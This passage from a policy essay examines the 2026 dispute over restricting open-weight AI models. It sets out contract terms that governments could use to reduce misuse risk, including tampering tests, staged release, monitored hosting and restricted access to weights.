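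The comparison exaggerates the problem for governments. An agency with a standard interface can replace a model far more easily than a carrier can replace the radios on its masts, and the committees themselves describe replacing a model as months of work. More importantly, downloaded weights keep working after a government restricts new releases. A dependent ministry would lose future upgrades but keep its current assistant, so it would have less reason to resist restrictions. However, dependence has already shaped lobbying by the private sector. In July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter opposing restrictions. It cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders built their products on open-weight models. DoorDash, one of the companies under investigation, signed another letter against restrictions that summer.

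### The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

The American dispute followed a restriction on closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Three days later, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

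In mid-July, the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which independent rankings placed second or third in the world, and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. American officials accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, meaning that it had trained its model on the outputs of American models. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. The administration was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026).

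The industry's main reply was an open letter dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mistral, and more than 270 by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The longer list in Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

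Several narrower proposals followed. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). By mid-October, the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, and Zhou (2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*) described a shift towards procurement bans and domestic competition. A CNBC report quoted by Slashdot mentioned bans that would also cover private companies serving the government.

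#### The case against restrictions

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. Its best argument is that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says, so defenders need similarly capable models that they can inspect and run themselves. Hugging Face's experience supports this. The letter also points out that closed models can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

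A ban would also be hard to define. Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how it would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. The essay argues that the law should target conduct, such as fraud and theft of trade secrets, and adds that the government can decline to buy particular models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that other countries might retaliate. A ban might also face a constitutional obstacle, because courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

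#### The case for restrictions

The case for restrictions is strongest when it concerns specific abilities. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, could build complete cyber exploits without help, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone could strip the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. The developer that made the comparison competes with Zhipu, but the US standards institute NIST also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far.

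The committee gives one example of harm, an attacker who broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This example is more specific than most of the incidents in the previous section. But DeepSeek also sells online access to its models, so the attacker may not have needed the public weights.

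Dario Amodei gave the most careful reply to the letter in a post for Anthropic. He rejects a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models because the likely attackers are not legitimate American businesses. He proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. He disagrees most with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years even if it goes well. This is a good objection because the letter's evidence comes almost entirely from computer security, where defenders can repair a flaw within days.

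#### Who gains from each position

Axios observed that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia, which has an interest in selling chips, is the clearest case. Replit, a coding platform that signed the letter, buys models from others and would welcome lower prices. The list on Microsoft's website includes Venice, apparently the seller of altered models described earlier. Schnapper-Casteras is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

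Anthropic would gain from weaker competition from open models, but its post opposes the ban that would help it most directly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout from the industry's campaign. Uren cites an unnamed source close to the administration who said that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months, but the evidence is thin and the source did not name the labs. OpenAI is a partial exception because it earns most of its money from closed models and still signed. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear letting the government decide which models companies can offer.

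*Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), from the trade group Business Software Alliance (BSA), tells American policymakers that agencies should not rule out open models and that responsibility should follow an organisation's conduct, not the release of weights. BSA (2026) also told a Franco-German task force that open-source status is not a meaningful indicator of digital sovereignty. The two positions are consistent if BSA's members want to sell both open and closed products to every government, without either being preferred. In a July letter to the Senate, BSA (2026) accepted "narrowly tailored safeguards" for frontier models that pose national security risks.

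#### What the dispute means for purchasing

The letter and Anthropic are closer than the headlines suggest. The letter opposes "premature restrictions" but supports rigorous evaluation, while Anthropic opposes a ban but wants mandatory tests. They differ mainly on what should happen when a model fails. Anthropic's position implies that the developer should not publish the model, but the letter does not address this.

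Procurement bans on Chinese models would do little about misuse. They would protect agencies from hidden flaws and slightly reduce Chinese developers' income, but criminals could still download the same weights. As Khawam concludes about export controls, restrictions work only at a few chokepoints once a model is published. The most useful time to act against misuse is before release, which is difficult when the developer is in another country. However, Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest, and Uren expects Beijing to lose patience with powerful public models whose safeguards are easy to remove.

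### The November 2026 framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI published the most detailed proposal for deciding when to release an open-weight model. In it, Tse and colleagues judge each release by four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after tampering, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the risk threshold when the first three factors together outweigh the fourth.

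Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. The developer of a closed model can choose which of these groups to admit, but a public release reaches all of them. They therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

The assessment puts the model in one of three zones:

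- **Green:** the remaining risk is acceptable even for altered versions, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer stages the release or limits access to vetted researchers or approved users.
- **Red:** the model crosses a danger line for a subject such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, so the developer suspends the release.

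The green zone is the most useful part for a purchasing office because it covers altered versions of the model as well as the one the developer tested. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a similar tiered system in which demonstrated safety determines how open a release may be.

The framework has two weaknesses as a basis for contracts. It relies on a "holistic judgment" across the four factors and gives no numbers, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones. It also recommends lighter measures for models well below the closed frontier. This is sensible while the frontier is fairly safe, but once the best closed models are dangerous, a model six months behind may be too. The red lines should catch such a model, but only if developers apply them regardless of what competitors have released.

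Tse and colleagues present Z.AI's delayed release of GLM-5.3, which followed tests by vetted security partners, as an example of careful staging. GLM-5.3 also appears to be the model that the House committee describes as able to build complete exploits. If both accounts are right, staging gave defenders some warning but did not keep attackers from getting a powerful ability.

### Contract terms that could reduce the risk

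Good terms could more than offset the effect of a mandate. In the example above, the mandate raised the chance of release from 60 to 65 percent, and the expected harm from $54 million to $58.5 million. If the government's terms also reduced the share that safeguards fail to stop from 90 to 80 percent, the expected harm would be:

0.65 × $100 million × 0.80 = $52 million

This is lower than it would have been without a mandate, because better safeguards also help in the 60 percent of cases where the developer would have published anyway. The two effects cancel out at about 83 percent. But the terms must cover the version the developer releases to the public, since a safer copy for the ministry alone would change nothing.

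| Term | Route it affects | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering tests before release | Demand, public funding, fine-tuned models | Computing and expert time | Weak tests, or no consequence for a bad result |
| Filtered training data | Demand, public funding | Lost scientific knowledge, early commitment | Search tools or retraining supply the missing facts |
| Staged release | Demand, public funding | Months of delay | The last stage arrives whatever the tests find |
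| Monitored hosting | Running a model | Staff, storage, privacy | Attackers use their own copies |
| Review of fine-tuned models | Fine-tuned models | Staff time | The review becomes a formality |
| Restricted weight access | Demand, fine-tuned models, partly dependence | Fees, security, less outside scrutiny | Theft, leaks or refusal by developers |

#### Tampering tests

A tampering clause would require the developer to attack its own model before release, or let an independent laboratory do so, and to publish the results. Tse and colleagues say the tests should cover methods including fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights, compression and merging with other models. They recommend retesting after any material change to the training data, the architecture or the tools the model can use.

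In its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing. A frontier developer could afford to spend that much on a test, since it is about 0.2 percent of the cost of a $500 million model. A small public project like Soofi would find it much harder, because $1 million would be 5 percent of its budget.

A contract clause that requires testing should also set a consequence for bad results, because otherwise the developer could release the model whatever the tests find. A government that pays for a release could withhold payment if the altered model gives much more help with biological weapons than existing open models do. An agency that downloads a model for free can't do that, but it could refuse to use models without published tests. At present that would leave it little choice, because only one of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues examined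 had published tests.

#### Filtered data

Filtering training data is cheap and has the best experimental record for specialised biology, and Tse and colleagues also consider it one of the most durable defences. But a developer has to filter before training, so a ministry that buys a finished model can only ask what the developer did, while a government that funds the training can require filtering from the start.

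Losing legitimate knowledge could be a serious problem for a health agency. A newer approach would train dangerous knowledge into separate modules, which the developer leaves out of the public version and supplies only to approved laboratories. Amodei's post mentions research on this by Anthropic and AE Studio, while Tse and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale. The approach would suit public purchasing well, because most agencies could use an open model while a few used a restricted one.

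#### Staged release

In a staged release, trusted testers receive the model first, then paying customers through a controlled service, and the public last. This gives security teams time to fix flaws that the model can find. The developer loses some publicity, and agencies that want to run the model locally have to wait. If agencies need it urgently, the government will press for a shorter delay, which leaves security teams less time for repairs.

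GLM-5.3 suggests that the clause should end each stage when the tests give an acceptable result, and should allow for the possibility that the public stage never comes. If the publication date is fixed, staging only delays release. A delay has some value for computer security, since defenders can install fixes in the meantime, but it would do little against biological weapons unless the extra months produced a vaccine or better screening.

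#### Monitored hosting

A hosting contract can require logs, filters and checks on who uses the model. These measures protect the government's own service from misuse by officials and by outsiders who gain access, but they have no effect on anyone who downloads the weights separately.

Monitoring also conflicts with one reason for running a model locally, which is to keep queries private. A log of every question that tax officials ask would be sensitive, so the agency would have to limit who can read it and how long to keep it. A broader rule would place similar duties on sites that host models, such as Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues see these sites as a main remaining point of control, though a determined user could get a copy of a model elsewhere.

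#### Review before publishing a fine-tuned model

An agency that wants to publish its model should first compare it with the original to check whether the new version refuses fewer dangerous requests, repeats private records from the training data, or has gained a specialised ability. A few days of work would probably be enough for a letter-writing model, but the agency should need approval from someone outside the project to publish a model trained on software flaws or laboratory data.

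This term is the cheapest in the table and the easiest to impose, because the government itself controls publication. Its main weakness is that reviewers may approve every request. The law could also prevent its use if a court ruled that fine-tuned weights are publicly owned software, but security exceptions like those in the Italian and Swiss rules should cover the dangerous cases.

#### Restricted weight access

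Restricted weight access gives a government its own copy of a model's weights without releasing them to the public, including criminals. The government can run the model offline, fine-tune it on confidential files and keep using it if the supplier shuts down. Because the developer can satisfy the government without publishing anything, government demand gives it almost no reason to release the weights publicly.

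Grogan argues that open weights give a government control because no supplier can withdraw them. But this follows from possession of the weights, and a private copy provides possession too. To match most of what an agency gets from an open licence, the contract would need to include:

- a permanent right to run the delivered version, even after the contract ends;
- the right to fine-tune it and to move it to another host;
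- access for independent auditors, including to the weights;
- delivery of later versions for a fixed period;
- rules for storing the weights and reporting a theft.

Such a copy would have kept working through an order like the one in June 2026, which cut off users of a hosted service. The American government could still refuse to let the next version leave the country, even if the supplier had agreed to fixed delivery dates.

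Theft is the main danger. If each government copy had a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, 20 copies would have an 18 percent chance of at least one leak. A single leak has much the same effect as publishing the model, except that honest researchers and small companies may not be able to use it legally. Developers may therefore refuse to supply their best models, or may insist on secure machines that they help manage. A government with poor security would do better to accept a dedicated hosted service, like the one in the French state's trial with Mistral.

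Restricting access to weights also reduces outside scrutiny. Thousands of people can look for faults in public weights, while a restricted copy might have a few dozen auditors. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* compares restricted access to researchers' use of medical databases, but says that applying the principle to AI would need careful new design. Medical researchers usually need only a small part of a database, whereas someone who can copy a model's weights has the whole model.

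Restricted access still looks like the best compromise for a ministry that wants privacy and control over a near-frontier model. It makes much less sense for older models, since equally good models already have public weights.

### The conflict with open-source licences

An open-source licence cannot restrict fields of use, so a government that requires one cannot use the licence to impose safety conditions. This matters little in practice, because use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy, as Tse and colleagues report, and the government can still impose the same conditions in its contract with a hosting company.

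Most of the terms above are compatible with an open-source licence because they apply before publication or bind someone other than the general public. A developer can filter its data, test the model under tampering and stage the release, then publish the weights under Apache 2.0. The model does not count as open source during the early stages, so a tender would have to accept a commitment to publish later. If the tests go badly, the developer would have to break either that commitment or the safety condition. The contract should state that safety comes first and that the developer keeps part of its payment if it withholds the weights for this reason. Otherwise the developer has a financial reason to find that its model is safe.

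Restricting access to a model's weights is incompatible with open source, which requires the freedom to redistribute. A government that wants to allow restricted access has to base its purchasing preference on whether the agency can run the model on its own machines, inspect it, change it and move it to another supplier. Models with public weights would easily meet this test, and a restricted copy could meet it with the right contract.

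If a purchasing rule allowed safety restrictions, suppliers could present commercial restrictions as safety measures, much as some already advertise partly closed models as open. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act accept narrow safety restrictions but not commercial ones. The rule could copy that distinction and require suppliers to name the specific danger each restriction addresses.

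Legal protection could be another incentive. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would normally reduce liability for developers who meet set conditions. If those conditions included tampering tests and filtered data, developers would have a reason to adopt both even for models that no government pays for.
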